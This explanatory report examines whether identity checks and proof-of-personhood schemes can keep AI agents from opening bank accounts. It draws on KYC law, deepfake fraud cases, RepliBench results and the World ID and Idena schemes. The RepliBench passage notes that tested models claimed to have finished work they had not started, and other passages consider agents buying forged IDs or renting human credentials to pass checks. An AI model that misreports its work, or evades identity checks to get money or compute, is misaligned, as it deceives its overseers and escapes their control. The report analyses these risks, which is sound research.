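The US rule requires individuals to give a date of birth and all other customers, such as corporations, partnerships and trusts, to prove that they exist, for instance with certified articles of incorporation or a government-issued business licence. An AI has neither a birth date nor founding documents. Under FinCEN's definitions, an account for an entity that is not a legal person belongs to the individual who opens it.

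The EU regulation sets out what information to collect from natural persons, legal entities, trustees and "other organisations that have legal capacity under national law". An AI might fit the last group if a member state gave it legal capacity and counted it as an organisation. Even then, the bank would have to record the names of the people empowered to represent it. If a bank cannot find the human who ultimately owns a company, it must instead identify the senior managers, who must also be natural persons. A bank that cannot complete these steps must refuse the customer and consider reporting the attempt.

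When an agent opens an account for another person, the bank must treat that person as the customer and identify them, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual for US bank examiners. The rule was written with human agents in mind, but it also suits services like Meow's, where an AI fills in the forms and the person it acts for proves their identity. If an AI acted for no one, the bank would have no person to identify.

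The EU regulation also requires banks to identify "any person purporting to act on behalf of the customer" and to verify that person's authority. A bank could treat an AI agent as a tool, like the customer's banking app, so that only the customer is acting. If the bank treated the agent as a representative, it would need a birthplace and nationality, which the agent doesn't have, so it could not lawfully proceed. The first reading fits the wording better, since an AI is not a person. Under that reading, a bank must identify a human assistant who takes over an account but not an AI agent doing the same job.

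A country outside the EU could let its banks accept AI customers, since FATF leaves the details to national law. But EU banks must assess a foreign bank's anti-money-laundering controls and the quality of its supervision before they agree to process payments for it. A bank known for serving customers with no human behind them could lose access to much of the world's payment system. For now, an honest AI is far more likely to succeed with services that don't check identity.

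### People who have no papers

Stricter checks also shut out real people. Malawi's government says that 99% of its population now has a biometric identity card. A bank there that accepted only this card would still exclude one person in a hundred, and the people excluded are unlikely to be wealthy.

Both sets of rules make allowances for people who lack the usual documents or details. A US bank must plan for customers who cannot show a current photo ID. Someone with no home or business address can give the address of a relative or another contact, and someone still waiting for a taxpayer number can open an account once the bank confirms that they have applied. AMLA's draft still requires the usual information from homeless or otherwise vulnerable people, but it lets banks obtain it by "other credible means". For a child without a passport, that could be a birth certificate, along with checks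 on the parent.

These allowances also make fraud easier, because a bank that accepts weaker evidence from a homeless man must accept it from anyone who convincingly claims to be in his position. The bank can reduce the danger by limiting what the account can do. The EU regulation already treats limited services designed to widen access as a sign of lower risk, and it lets banks restrict the number, size and type of transactions until verification is complete.

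An account that can receive wages or benefits and pay out up to €500 a month would greatly help someone who otherwise has to live on cash, but it would be much less useful to an AI trying to rent a large amount of computing power. To spend €50,000 a month, the AI would need a hundred such accounts, giving the bank a hundred chances to notice the same face, device or pattern of payments. The limits work less well if the AI can spread those accounts across many banks that don't share information with each other.

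## How often do fake identities get through remote identity checks?

Police in the Netherlands and Hong Kong have caught people who used fake identities to open dozens of bank accounts online. The success rate of a given fake is much harder to estimate. Published figures range from 0.05% to 83%, largely because they measure different things. Nearly all of these figures concern human fraudsters who used AI to alter pictures. The evidence on AI systems acting alone comes from simulated checks.

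### Whose identity, and what proof?

A fraudster claims an identity and produces evidence for it, and either can be fake. A stolen identity is used without its owner's consent, while a synthetic identity has no real owner. A forged document is an ID that no authority issued, or a genuine one that someone has altered. A generated face is a picture or video that software has made or changed to show the wrong person, or a person who doesn't exist. One application can combine a stolen name, a forged card and a generated face that matches the card.

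A stolen identity can work without any fake pictures. The Decoder's *Generative AI turns identity theft into an industrial-scale operation* covers an investigation by Bloomberg reporter Jennah Haque, who received a welcome package from a college she had never applied to. Someone had sent 13 college applications and several financial aid requests in her name, which could have brought in over $50,000 in loans. The only mistake was a high school in Alabama she had never been to. The applicant's personal details, including the social security number, matched hers, so a check against official records would have confirmed them all.

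A wholly invented person has no records to check, so a fraudster may build a synthetic identity around a few real details. Once an account is open, a synthetic identity has an advantage over a stolen one because there is no victim to receive an unexpected parcel and complain. *Beyond frictionless KYC*, an article from the document-security company Keesing Technologies, mentions US charges in March 2026 over bank accounts that fraudsters had opened with synthetic identities. It also cites an INTERPOL assessment from the same month, in which member countries reported more AI-assisted fraud of this kind. The article does not estimate how many synthetic identities pass identity checks.

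### Why distance helps the forger

A clerk in a bank branch can tilt a passport to see its security features and look at the person who handed it over. A remote check usually has only a photograph of the document, a selfie or short video, and some technical information about the applicant's device. Keesing Technologies points out that many of a passport's physical protections are useless in a photograph, though the company has a commercial interest in the physical inspections it recommends.

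Fraudsters can supply false data in two broad ways. In a presentation attack, they put something false in front of a real camera, such as a printed photograph. In an injection attack, they replace the camera's output with a false video, which the bank receives as if the camera had just recorded it. A liveness check that looks for blinking and natural movement may catch the photograph, but a good generated video shows these too. To catch an injected video, the bank also needs evidence that the images came from a real camera.

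### What police and courts have counted

In June 2026, a Dutch court sentenced an Amsterdam man to two and a half years in prison, with six months suspended, for opening accounts at the bank ABN AMRO in other people's names. Prosecutors counted 46 accounts and the court counted 47, according to Security.NL's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes*. He used deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered pictures of people. Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) reports that he doctored images of his own face and that some of the identity documents he used came from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat. Criminals used the accounts to withdraw cash and to run scams in which a caller pretends to be from the victim's bank.

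ABN AMRO began investigating in May 2025 after an internal alert. Someone had opened an account with a passport that showed a woman and a selfie that showed a man, according to Security.NL's *OM eist celstraf voor omzeilen van ID-scan en verificatiemethodes van bank*. Almost any clerk would have rejected that pair, so at least one of the accounts seems to have got through more because the two pictures weren't compared properly than because a deepfake was convincing.

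The man told the court that he had answered a TikTok post offering easy work. NL Times' *Amsterdam man opened nearly 50 bank accounts* reports his claim that a contact he knew only as "Mick" offered him cryptocurrency for photos and videos of himself. If that is true, he was acting at least partly as someone else's recruit. Police arrested a second suspect, aged 38, on 28 October 2026, and Blik op nieuws' *Man (38) verdacht van oplichting bank blijft langer vastzitten* reports that judges have since extended his detention by 30 days.

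The Dutch authorities counted the successful applications but did not say how many the bank refused, so the success rate is unknown. Police in Hong Kong counted both successful and refused applications.

RTHK (2023), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported the first case there in which police caught fraudsters using face-swapping to take out loans. The six suspects impersonated people who had reported losing their identity cards. They opened 54 bank accounts with cards from at least eight people, according to The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK200000 using deepfake face swap program*, but lenders approved only four of up to 90 loan applications, lending HK$200,000 (about US$26,000) in total.

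In a later case, police arrested eight people and said that 30 of 44 recorded attempts to open accounts had succeeded. The South China Morning Post reports that the group laundered more than HK$1 million (about US$129,000), or roughly US$4,300 per account. Police arrested 22 people in another group, which applied for 23 accounts at seven banks and payment platforms and got 19, according to The Standard's *Police dismantle AI driven fraud syndicate arresting 22*.

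| Hong Kong case | What the group applied for | Applications | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six arrests, 2023 | Loans | Up to 90 | 4 | About 4% |
| Eight arrests | Bank accounts | 44 | 30 | 68% |
| 22 arrests | Accounts at banks and payment platforms | 23 | 19 | 83% |

Lenders also check whether an applicant can repay, so they may refuse a fake applicant for poor credit, as they would an honest one. The low rate for loans therefore does not mean that lenders were better at spotting swapped faces.

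Fraudsters used AI-made deepfakes or false identities to open about 250 of 500,000 new accounts at Italy's banks in 2024, or 0.05%, according to CERTFin, which tracks cyber threats to Italian finance. CERTFin had no record of any such case in 2023. Panetta (2025) cited these figures in *Finance and innovation for the future of the economy*, a speech he gave as governor of the Bank of Italy.

### How 0.05% and 68% can both be right

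The Italian figure is the share of new accounts that turned out to be false, while the 68% from Hong Kong is the share of one group's applications that succeeded. Neither figure is the chance that the next fake identity will pass, and both leave out false accounts that nobody has noticed.

Suppose fraudsters make *a* fake applications in a year, each passes with probability *p*, and banks later discover a share *d* of the false accounts. The number of false accounts on record is then

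*a* × *p* × *d*

Italy's 250 is this product, and many combinations of the three numbers would produce it. The combinations below are invented.

| Fake applications | Pass rate | False accounts opened | Share discovered | False accounts on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 250 | 100% | 250 |
| 25,000 | 2% | 500 | 50% | 250 |
| 5,000 | 50% | 2,500 | 10% | 250 |

In the second row the checks stop 98% of fakes, and in the third they stop only half and miss most of the damage afterwards. An Italian bank supervisor who saw only the last column could not tell these situations apart. The jump from zero to 250 is also ambiguous, because banks may have started looking for such cases in 2024.

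The Hong Kong rates come only from groups that police caught. Suppose 100 groups make 40 applications each. Ninety groups fail every time, and the other ten succeed 70% of the time. If police investigate only when money has gone missing, they will report a success rate of about 70%, although the rate for all 4,000 applications is 7%. A bank that rejects a clumsy forgery may also never link it to a particular group, so police probably miss more failures than successes. But the most skilful groups may never get caught, which would lower the reported rates.

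These rates still show that *p* was well above zero. In the last two Hong Kong cases, working checks at real institutions accepted 49 fakes, so the checks hindered these groups but did not stop them. The rates also depend on which banks the groups chose. A group that finds one weak check can keep returning to it, and its success rate is then a poor guide to how often fakes would pass at other banks.

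Complaints are an even rougher guide, because they miss fraud that victims haven't noticed and fraud that uses synthetic identities, which have no victim to complain. Mulassano reports in *Il Sole 24 Ore* that the Bank of Italy received 750 fraud reports from customers in 2025. Just under half involved the theft of login details or payment codes, or the use of the victim's identity to take out loans or open accounts.

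We can infer some limits on the pass rate from prices. In August 2025, Dutch police and the FBI shut down a website that sold images of forged identity documents. Buyers had paid about $1.47 million for 236,002 images of US documents, Help Net Security reported in April 2026. That is about $6 per image. Verified cryptocurrency accounts sell for at least $200, so if the image were a seller's only expense, a pass rate of 3% would cover it. Sellers have other costs and need a higher rate, but forgeries this cheap can support a business in which most attempts fail.

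### What tests of tools and detectors can add

Testers could get a better estimate by sending known fakes to checks already in use and counting how many pass. They would also have to count how many genuine applicants the same checks refuse, because a check that refused everybody would catch every fake.

A detector's false alarm rate, the share of honest applicants it wrongly flags, is important because honest applicants vastly outnumber fraudsters. Suppose 500,000 honest people and 500 fraudsters apply for accounts. A detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of honest applicants would flag 450 fraudsters and 5,000 honest people. A bank that refused everyone flagged would turn away about 11 honest applicants for each fraudster. It could instead send flagged cases to human reviewers, or make the detector less strict and let more fakes through. A seller who advertises only the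 90% leaves out the false alarm rate, which a bank needs to decide whether the product is practical to use.

The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) examines 17 face-swapping tools and eight tools for replacing a camera's output, all discussed or advertised online between July 2024 and April 2025. Only five of the 17 could swap faces in real time, and three of those could also feed the result into a live check. Six could reproduce subtle expressions. These counts come from the tools' documentation and websites, not from tests, so they may overstate what the tools can do.

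Three of the eight camera tools were free, and the others cost between about $10 and $3,000. Most had trouble keeping their video in sync with random instructions, such as to smile or turn the head. The researchers concluded that most seemed unable to reliably defeat modern checks that used such instructions and tested the integrity of the app. They did not try the tools against every commercial product, and they rated risks as higher or lower without giving pass rates.

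The study's summary is more alarming, describing some tools as already capable of undermining remote KYC checks. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a tool that fails against the best checks may still work against old ones, and a fraudster can choose where to apply. The sample also dates from early 2025 or before, and the researchers expected face swaps to become more convincing within 12 to 15 months of the study's publication in January 2026.

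Human review may not be a reliable backup. Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which people correctly identified AI-generated voices only about 60% of the time. The magazine argues from this that human review of deepfakes is no longer reliable. But the experiment tested voices, whereas a bank employee compares a selfie with a passport photograph. The Dutch passport and selfie suggest that a human reviewer can still catch some mistakes.

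The "nearly 500 percent" in that headline is a projection by Shufti, a company that sells identity checks. Shufti expects deepfake identity fraud to rise by 495% in 2026. About 94% of that projected rise comes from AI-made documents, which were the smallest group in 2025, at 11.9% of its cases, and which Shufti expects to increase by 3,892%. Shufti also uses "synthetic identity" to mean a wholly generated face, which may appear alongside a real person's stolen details.

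The World Economic Forum repeats similar figures from two other sellers. iProov reported a 783% increase in injection attacks in 2024, and Jumio reported an 88% rise in 2025. These figures count only attacks that the companies detected, so they can rise because a company has more customers or better detectors. Fraud can also remain rare after a steep increase. Italy's recorded cases went from none to 250 but still made up only one in 2,000 new accounts.

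### Can an AI system pass by itself?

People planned and carried out the frauds in the Dutch and Hong Kong cases, and used AI to make the pictures. An AI agent acting alone would have to find or invent an identity, produce the evidence, and get it through the check without a person to correct its mistakes.

All seven models tested on RepliBench in 2025 failed its simulated know-your-customer (KYC) check. The simulation covered only part of a remote identity check, since it asked for still pictures rather than live video and involved no real institution's fraud team. The AI Security Institute concluded from the failures that models would face significant barriers to using the traditional financial system "without human enablers".

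A model can fail a task that it is able to do. Across the benchmark, some models noticed the environment was simulated and refused to continue. Others skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious, or claimed to have finished work they had not started. If any of this happened in the KYC task, the score would underestimate what a model could do if it attempted every step.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found rapid improvement on RepliBench as a whole. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 evaluations, while two models had exceeded 60% by summer 2025. These success rates cover many kinds of task, not just identity checks, and the Institute gave no separate score for KYC. In describing the 11 evaluations, the Institute mentions obtaining computing power but not money, so the KYC task may not have been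 among them.

The Institute said that these tasks were simplified versions of real actions and that models were still unlikely to copy themselves successfully in real conditions. It had seen no evidence of models trying to do so spontaneously. But the newest models in its report date from October 2025, so neither set of results is a good guide to what an agent could do in late 2026.

An agent may not need to draw a convincing card, because one with a cryptocurrency wallet could in principle buy a forged image, as hundreds of thousands of people apparently did from the site that Dutch police shut down. It would still have to match a face to the card, pass any liveness check and avoid detection through its device or internet connection. Succeeding at each step separately does not show that an agent can complete all of them in one application.

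Some people in fraud prevention say that agents already do much of this work. According to The Decoder's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, some agents look for stolen personal data, others contact several banks under different names, and others fill in credit applications. A US financial-aid employee thought it would be nearly impossible for so many applications to arrive in such a short time without AI. That suspicion is reasonable, but simpler automated software can also submit forms quickly. Even if these accounts are accurate, they describe criminals directing agents, not agents deciding to commit fraud.

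### What happens after a fake gets in

A bank that accepts a fake can still limit the damage by closing the account. Suppose an AI agent needs *k* accounts open at any time, each account lasts *L* weeks on average, and each application passes with probability *p*. The agent must then make

*k* / (*L* × *p*)

applications a week. If it needs ten accounts, they last 50 weeks, and one application in ten passes, it has to apply twice a week. If banks close the accounts after five weeks, it must apply 20 times a week, and each application gives them another chance to recognise a face, device or document.

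It is unclear how long false accounts last, because the Dutch and Hong Kong authorities described how long the schemes ran but did not say how long each account stayed open. The Hong Kong group that police arrested in 2023 was active from September 2022 to July 2023. According to the South China Morning Post, a second group operated from September 2024 to April 2025. Banks may have closed many of the accounts before the schemes ended, but not fast enough to stop either scheme within its first few months.

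Some fraudsters deliberately make false accounts look like those of reliable customers for a long time. Naureen Ali of the credit bureau TransUnion told Bloomberg that they start with small credit lines at local banks, move on to larger ones, and finally borrow as much as they can and disappear. An AI agent that used an account only to receive income and pay for computing power might never do the heavy borrowing that exposes human fraudsters.

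Banks could catch some fakes sooner by sharing information, even when the pictures are perfect. In all three Hong Kong cases, the groups used identity cards that people had already reported lost. A bank with an up-to-date list of lost card numbers could have refused the cards without judging the face. In the 2023 case, the group opened 54 accounts with the identities of at least eight people, possibly as many as seven accounts per person. Several banks together could notice this even though a single bank might miss it.

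Hong Kong's banks lacked much of this information. Francis Fong, of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation, told the South China Morning Post that they had "no way to verify all Hongkongers' faces". A fake name with a matching fake card could pass an electronic check. Access to a government database would help, but it would also give banks sensitive data about millions of honest people.

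ABN AMRO might have linked the accounts long before the police did if its software had compared each new selfie with earlier ones. The court found that the face shape, hair and beard in the doctored pictures matched the defendant's, and investigators recognised the backgrounds as places where he had stayed. This comparison is less useful against an AI agent that generates a different face each time.

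Banks can also ask for signed documents, such as a passport with a chip. Keesing Technologies reviewed cases of chip fraud and found that fraudsters often don't need to copy the chip, because some banks fall back on a weaker check if it is missing or damaged. The company recommends treating an unreadable chip as a warning sign and asking for stronger proof, such as a visit to a branch.

If the Hong Kong banks had required signed documents, they could have stopped applications that relied on altered pictures of lost cards. They would have had more trouble stopping the people who lent their accounts to the last group, because someone who applies in their own name can present a genuine card and their own face. That group moved about HK$190 million through 18 accounts, and the South China Morning Post reports that 15 of the 22 people arrested were stooges who held accounts for it.

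## Can proof-of-personhood schemes keep AI systems out?

Some proof-of-personhood schemes can stop an AI system from enrolling by itself, because enrolment requires a human body. A working scheme can also require another human's time for each extra account. But a credential alone can't show whether the person who obtained it is the one using it now. On Idena, the scheme that researchers have studied most closely, 23 operators came to control at least two-fifths of the accounts, although real people had passed the tests.

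### Why strangers are hard to count

Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a trusted central authority, a computer on a network has no sure way to tell whether two unfamiliar identities belong to different machines or to the same one. The only exceptions require conditions that he considered unrealistic for any large network.

If a computer tests strangers by giving each one a task that uses up storage or processing power, an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can do the work of ρ participants and claim ρ identities. For example, if the weakest participant has an old phone and the attacker rents a server 1,000 times as powerful, the server can pass for 1,000 phones. The tests must take place simultaneously, because otherwise the attacker can reuse the same hardware for each test in turn and collect identities without limit.

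Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If each newcomer needs *q* members to vouch for them, then *q* colluding attackers can vouch for any number of invented members. If honest members test newcomers at different times, even one attacker with modest resources can gain multiple identities by showing a different name to each group of *q* members. With 1,000 honest members and *q* = 10, that attacker gets 100 identities.

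*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* takes this proof to mean that only trusted certification could eliminate Sybil attacks completely. But Douceur did not explain how an authority could ensure that nobody gets two certificates. According to the survey, someone has to check this manually or in person, and the authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

Designers have responded in two ways, which they often combine. One is to rely on an issuer that people already trust, such as a government. The other is to base the scheme on a resource that every person has in almost equal amounts, so that ρ stays close to one. The body is one such resource, since a rich attacker can buy a thousand servers but has only one body. Attention is another, since most people can concentrate on only one test at a time. But an operator can run as many copies of an AI system as they can pay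 for, so schemes that test thinking are more exposed to AI than schemes that check for a body.

### Five ways to limit people to one account

In 2008, Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties". Everyone who wants a credential attends an event in person, which an AI can't do, and leaves with one token without showing any ID. Several towns can hold events at the same hour, since nobody can attend more than one. In *Proof-of-Personhood* (2017), Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues built a cryptocurrency on this principle of tying online identities to physical people while keeping them anonymous. However, people must be free and able to travel at a fixed time, and a dishonest organiser could issue tokens for people who never came.

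Other schemes rely on members vouching for one another. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) reviews these schemes. A few trusted members start the network, and newcomers join when enough members vouch for them. Adler and colleagues think this can work well for showing that someone exists but less well for showing that they have joined only once. A woman could get one credential through her colleagues and another through her chess club. An AI might also persuade members who know it only online to vouch for it.

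Idena, a blockchain project launched in August 2019, tested all its participants at the same time. According to *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024), the sessions took place every one to three weeks at an hour announced in advance, and each participant had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed a set of pictures in different orders, only one of which told a sensible story. An account had to pass four sessions to reach full "human" status and keep passing to retain it. The researchers estimate anecdotally that a few very quick people could run two accounts, or in very rare cases three.

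Bots failed to create fake Idena accounts during the study, which ended in May 2022. AI systems have since become much better at visual puzzles. An AI that could solve Idena's puzzles could take thousands of tests in the same two minutes, so the deadline would exclude slow humans more than software.

Government-backed schemes rely on an existing limit, such as a state giving each resident only one tax number, so that an issuer can give out one credential per number. Adler and colleagues point out that the issuer can mark a number as used without recording which credential its holder received. British Columbia already issues a similar credential, and a digital identity wallet could hold one.

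Biometric schemes measure part of the body, such as an iris or fingerprint, and compare the result with the measurements of everyone already enrolled. Nearly everyone can be measured this way, whereas around 850 million people have no official identity document. But the issuer has to trust the scanner, and people have to trust the issuer with data about their bodies.

| Scheme | What limits people to one | Could an AI enrol alone? | How someone might get extras |
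|---|---|---|---|
| In-person gatherings | Nobody can be in two places | No | A dishonest organiser |
| Vouching | Members recognise each other | Possibly, if nobody has to meet it | Separate social circles |
| Simultaneous tests | Too little time for a second test | Yes, if it can solve the puzzles | Exceptional speed, or AI |
| Government-backed | One official number per person | Only with forged or stolen evidence | Duplicate or fraudulent documents |
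| Biometrics | A search for earlier matches | Only by defeating the scanner | A missed match or a compromised scanner |

The last column leaves out buying or renting a credential from its holder, which can work against all five.

### How World ID works

World ID, originally part of the Worldcoin project, is by far the largest biometric scheme designed for proof of personhood. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded its main developer, Tools for Humanity. According to The Block's *World launches World ID suite for banks* (2026), World claimed to have verified more than 18 million people in October 2026, up from nearly 18 million in March. That is about one in 460 people worldwide.

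To enrol, a person visits an Orb, a device that photographs their irises. Other sensors in the device, including heat sensors, check that the subject is a live human and not a picture or model. Software then converts the texture of the iris into an iris code, a long string of ones and zeros.

World compares this code with the codes of everyone already enrolled. Two codes from the same eye never match exactly, because the lighting and angle change, but they differ in far fewer places than codes from different eyes. If the new code is close enough to an old one, World rejects the person as a duplicate.

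If the search finds no match, the person's phone creates a secret key, and World adds a corresponding public entry to a list of valid credentials. The key does not come from the iris, so someone who stole a person's iris data could not use it to calculate the key or empty that person's cryptocurrency wallet.

When a website asks for proof of personhood, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the user knows the secret behind some entry on the list. The website can check the proof but can't work out which entry belongs to the user.

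That would still allow one person to open a hundred accounts, so the phone also calculates a number called a nullifier from its secret key *k* and the name of the service *s*:

*n* = *H*(*k*, *s*)

*H* is a function that is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. A person always produces the same *n* at a given dating site, so the site can refuse them a second account. The same person produces a different *n* at a bank, so the bank and the dating site can't tell that they share a customer.

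These proofs protect the list only after enrolment. World accepts in its white paper, quoted by Ohlhaver and colleagues, that determined attackers may spoof or compromise an Orb. Attackers who succeeded could add people who don't exist, and those entries would produce valid proofs. An AI system that wanted World IDs without human help would probably have to attack the scanner or the software around it.

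### Searching 18 million people for a duplicate

World must compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, so even a tiny error rate can cause trouble. Let *f* be the false-match rate, the chance that one comparison wrongly treats two different people as the same person. If *N* people have enrolled and errors are independent, the chance of wrongly rejecting a newcomer is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*N*</sup>

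When the chance of wrongly rejecting a newcomer is small, it is close to *N* × *f*, the number of people enrolled times the false-match rate. With 18 million people enrolled, keeping wrongful rejections under 1% requires a false-match rate below about 6 in 10 billion. A rate of one in a million might be fine for unlocking a phone, where the software makes one comparison with the owner. With 18 million people enrolled, it would produce an average of 18 false matches per newcomer, and almost nobody new could join.

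Scanning both eyes makes the target easier to reach. Suppose a scanner wrongly matches a single eye once in every 50,000 comparisons, and the system rejects people only if both eyes match. If the errors in each eye were independent, the combined rate would be 4 in 10 billion, which is low enough to meet the target. The errors may not be fully independent, because a faulty lens or bad lighting can spoil both pictures.

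The target also gets harder to meet as the scheme grows. With 8.3 billion people enrolled, the false-match rate would have to be about 1 in a trillion. If it stayed at 6 in 10 billion, the system would wrongly reject about 99% of the last people to join. At that rate, even growing from 18 million to 36 million enrolled would mean wrongly turning away roughly 270,000 people.

World could avoid some of these rejections by requiring a closer match before refusing anyone, but the search would then miss more real duplicates. If it missed 1% of them, an operator who sent 10,000 enrolled people back for a second scan would gain about 100 extra credentials. Adler and colleagues add that biometric accuracy can differ between demographic groups, so the error rate for some people may be much higher than the average.

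A woman whom World wrongly rejects would also have trouble appealing. World would treat her as already enrolled, and because it deliberately stores little about its users, it would have little evidence for correcting the mistake.

### The case for personhood credentials

World ID is one possible design for a personhood credential. In 2024, Adler and colleagues set out what any such credential should do, without recommending a particular system. Their group included researchers from OpenAI and Microsoft and thanked Sandro Herbig of Tools for Humanity for contributing to the ideas.

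Each issuer should give a person at most one personhood credential. People should also be able to use it under a different pseudonym at each service, so that nobody can connect their activities, even if the issuer and the services share all their records. Without this privacy, the credential could be used to track its holder across services.

The proposal relies on cryptography and on AI's inability to pass for a person offline. Cryptography is the stronger barrier because it depends on mathematical problems that neither people nor AI systems know how to solve efficiently. However, an attacker may not need to solve them if they can steal a key from a badly protected phone.

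The offline barrier depends on how the issuer enrols people. Adler and colleagues don't insist that applicants meet the issuer, and would accept a passport, for instance, as evidence that its holder once appeared somewhere in person. If an issuer checked the passport's signed chip and made sure the applicant was its holder, an AI would still need a human's help. If it accepted a photograph of the passport and a selfie, an AI could try the same fakes that have fooled banks.

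They also acknowledge several limits. A service may find it hard to detect that a verified person has let an AI run their account. Issuers can create false credentials for themselves. A dishonest website could trick a user into uploading a government ID by pretending that their credential needs renewing. Credentials also don't stop companies from tracking people in other ways, such as by recognising their browsers.

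### What happened when people rented out their accounts

Adler and colleagues warn that "authentication farms" could develop, in which people verify accounts and hand them to AI-powered users. World itself offers a tool that lets people openly lend their proof of personhood to an AI agent. Someone who secretly sold a credential would give the buyer the same ability to appear human.

There is little public evidence about how often people sell World IDs. In May 2023, before the project's official launch, cryptocurrency news sites reported that sellers were offering verified accounts to buyers in China for around $30. An asking price doesn't show how many accounts were sold or how long they kept working.

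Idena provides much better evidence because its blockchain recorded payments publicly. To discourage account sales, its designers locked 20% of each account's earnings, which the owner could withdraw only by giving up the account's verified status. A buyer therefore risked the seller keeping a copy of the key, taking the locked money and destroying the account. Ohlhaver and colleagues found that this arrangement, together with the regular tests, did discourage account trading.

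Paying people to take the tests worked better. Operators kept the secret keys and collected the rewards. The researchers noticed many accounts sending their earnings to the same wallet at the same moment, which suggested that one person controlled them. They also found modified versions of Idena's software that hid the keys from the people taking the tests. A Russian operator admitted recruiting more than 500 people, and an Indonesian operator had over 1,400 paid accounts.

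By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least about 40% of Idena's accounts and distributed about 48% of its rewards. The three largest controlled about 19% of accounts. If the network was still near its peak of 15,778 accounts, reached a few weeks earlier, the 23 operators had an average of about 270 accounts each.

Money explains much of this. The median reward was $14 for about 15 minutes' work, while the researchers estimated median wages at $2.18 an hour in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia. An operator who paid the Russian median would have spent about 55 cents per test, or roughly $14 a year for a verified human account tested every two weeks, plus the cost of finding and managing the people.

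Some participants may have been happy with this bargain, since the operator handled the software and paid them in local currency. Ohlhaver and colleagues could not observe most of these private arrangements, but inferred that participants were mostly uninformed because operators fully controlled the accounts, yet there was almost no public advertising and there were few complaints. The evidence for shared control is stronger than the evidence about what participants understood. Nikulin founded Idena and Berman held its tokens, so neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate its failure.

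These operators were humans who used ordinary automation. The study shows that a participant can pass a two-minute test of humanity and leave someone else in control until the next one. An AI agent could take that control if it had the keys and a way to pay, though the study does not show that an agent could recruit hundreds of people by itself.

### Can the original owner take a credential back?

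Repeated checks make a bought credential less useful because the buyer needs the seller for each new check. Biometric Update's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* says World offers separate proofs that someone is a unique human and that they are present now. For a Zoom call, the user takes a selfie and the app compares it with a reference image from their visit to the Orb, according to TechRadar's *Zoom can now tell you for sure that the person you're speaking*.

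A buyer whose seller has disappeared can't get that selfie, but a buyer could keep paying the seller to take one for each check. If each selfie cost the buyer $1, a weekly check would add $52 a year to the price of an account, and a daily check would add $365. Honest users would have to take just as many selfies. A phone camera is also easier to deceive than a supervised scanner, so a buyer might try a generated face. Idena repeated its tests every one to three weeks and still failed to prevent renting.

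Letting the true owner recover a credential does more to discourage permanent sales, because the owner could sell it, then get a replacement from the issuer and cancel the buyer's copy. Suppose a bought account would otherwise earn $5 a month for three years, or $180 in total. If the seller has a 20% chance of reclaiming it each month, it lasts five months on average and earns $25, so a buyer who paid $30 would expect to lose money.

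Something like this may have happened on Idena. One operator complained that somebody had stolen his pool's balance, but the transactions suggested that a participant had obtained the keys and taken everyone's rewards.

Recovery weakens privacy because the issuer must know which credential to cancel, so it needs some link between the returning person and their entry on the list. If the pseudonyms work properly, that link need not reveal which websites the person uses, but a thief or government could use it to find out who holds which credential. Recovery also gives attackers another way in. Ohlhaver and colleagues note that someone with stolen iris data and a good enough way to fool the Orb might pose as the owner and take over their World ID.

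Issuers can store less information if they let credentials expire. A person who loses a phone waits for the old credential to run out and enrols again, so the issuer doesn't have to identify and cancel the old one. Shorter lifetimes reduce what someone who buys a credential can earn from it, but they require more work from everyone else. If 18 million people each spent half an hour a year renewing, the total would be nine million hours a year. Renewal would be hardest for people who live far from an enrolment site. A seller could also renew each year and sell the new credential.

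### What is a cap worth once credentials are for sale?

A limit of one credential per person can hold even if someone other than the person they were issued to controls half of the credentials. The operators on Idena still needed a human for nearly every account. Without the limit, one operator with suitable software could have created all of those accounts.

This matters most when an attacker needs many credentials. In 2017, bots submitted nearly 18 million comments to a US government consultation on internet regulation. If the regulator had accepted one comment per credential, the same campaign would have needed almost as many people as World has ever enrolled. At $30 each, their credentials would have cost about $540 million. The price would probably have risen long before the attacker found enough sellers, because people with only one credential have more reason to keep it.

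The protection also depends on the size of the community. To control a tenth of the accounts on a forum with 100,000 genuine members, an attacker would need about 11,100 credentials, which would cost $333,000 at the same price. On a forum with 5,000 members, the attacker would need only about 560, for less than $17,000. An AI agent that needed a single account could get one for $30 on either forum.

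A cap also makes bans more effective. A service that bans an account can recognise the same credential if its holder tries to return, so the attacker has to find another human. However, the ban works only at that service, because the privacy rules prevent it from warning others that the credential belongs to a spammer. The attacker can therefore use one $30 credential to open an account at each of 30 services, at an average cost of $1 per account.

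Idena found a partial solution for voting. From March 2021, participants could openly delegate their accounts to a pool, which ran the necessary software for them but had only one vote. By May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts made up about 61% of the network and earned 70% of the rewards, but had only 2.4% of the votes. Declaring a pool reduced its operator's running costs, but an operator who wanted votes more than money would have had a reason to keep the pool hidden.

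### Privacy, exclusion and power

Critics of biometric schemes object to collecting the data at all, because people can replace a stolen password but not their irises. World's defenders reply that websites never receive the iris code, and that a zero-knowledge proof reveals much less than the passport photograph and selfie that many companies request. World also says that it now divides each code among several organisations, which can search for duplicates without any one of them seeing the whole code. This limits what one thief can steal, but users still have to trust that the Orb handles the original image as promised.

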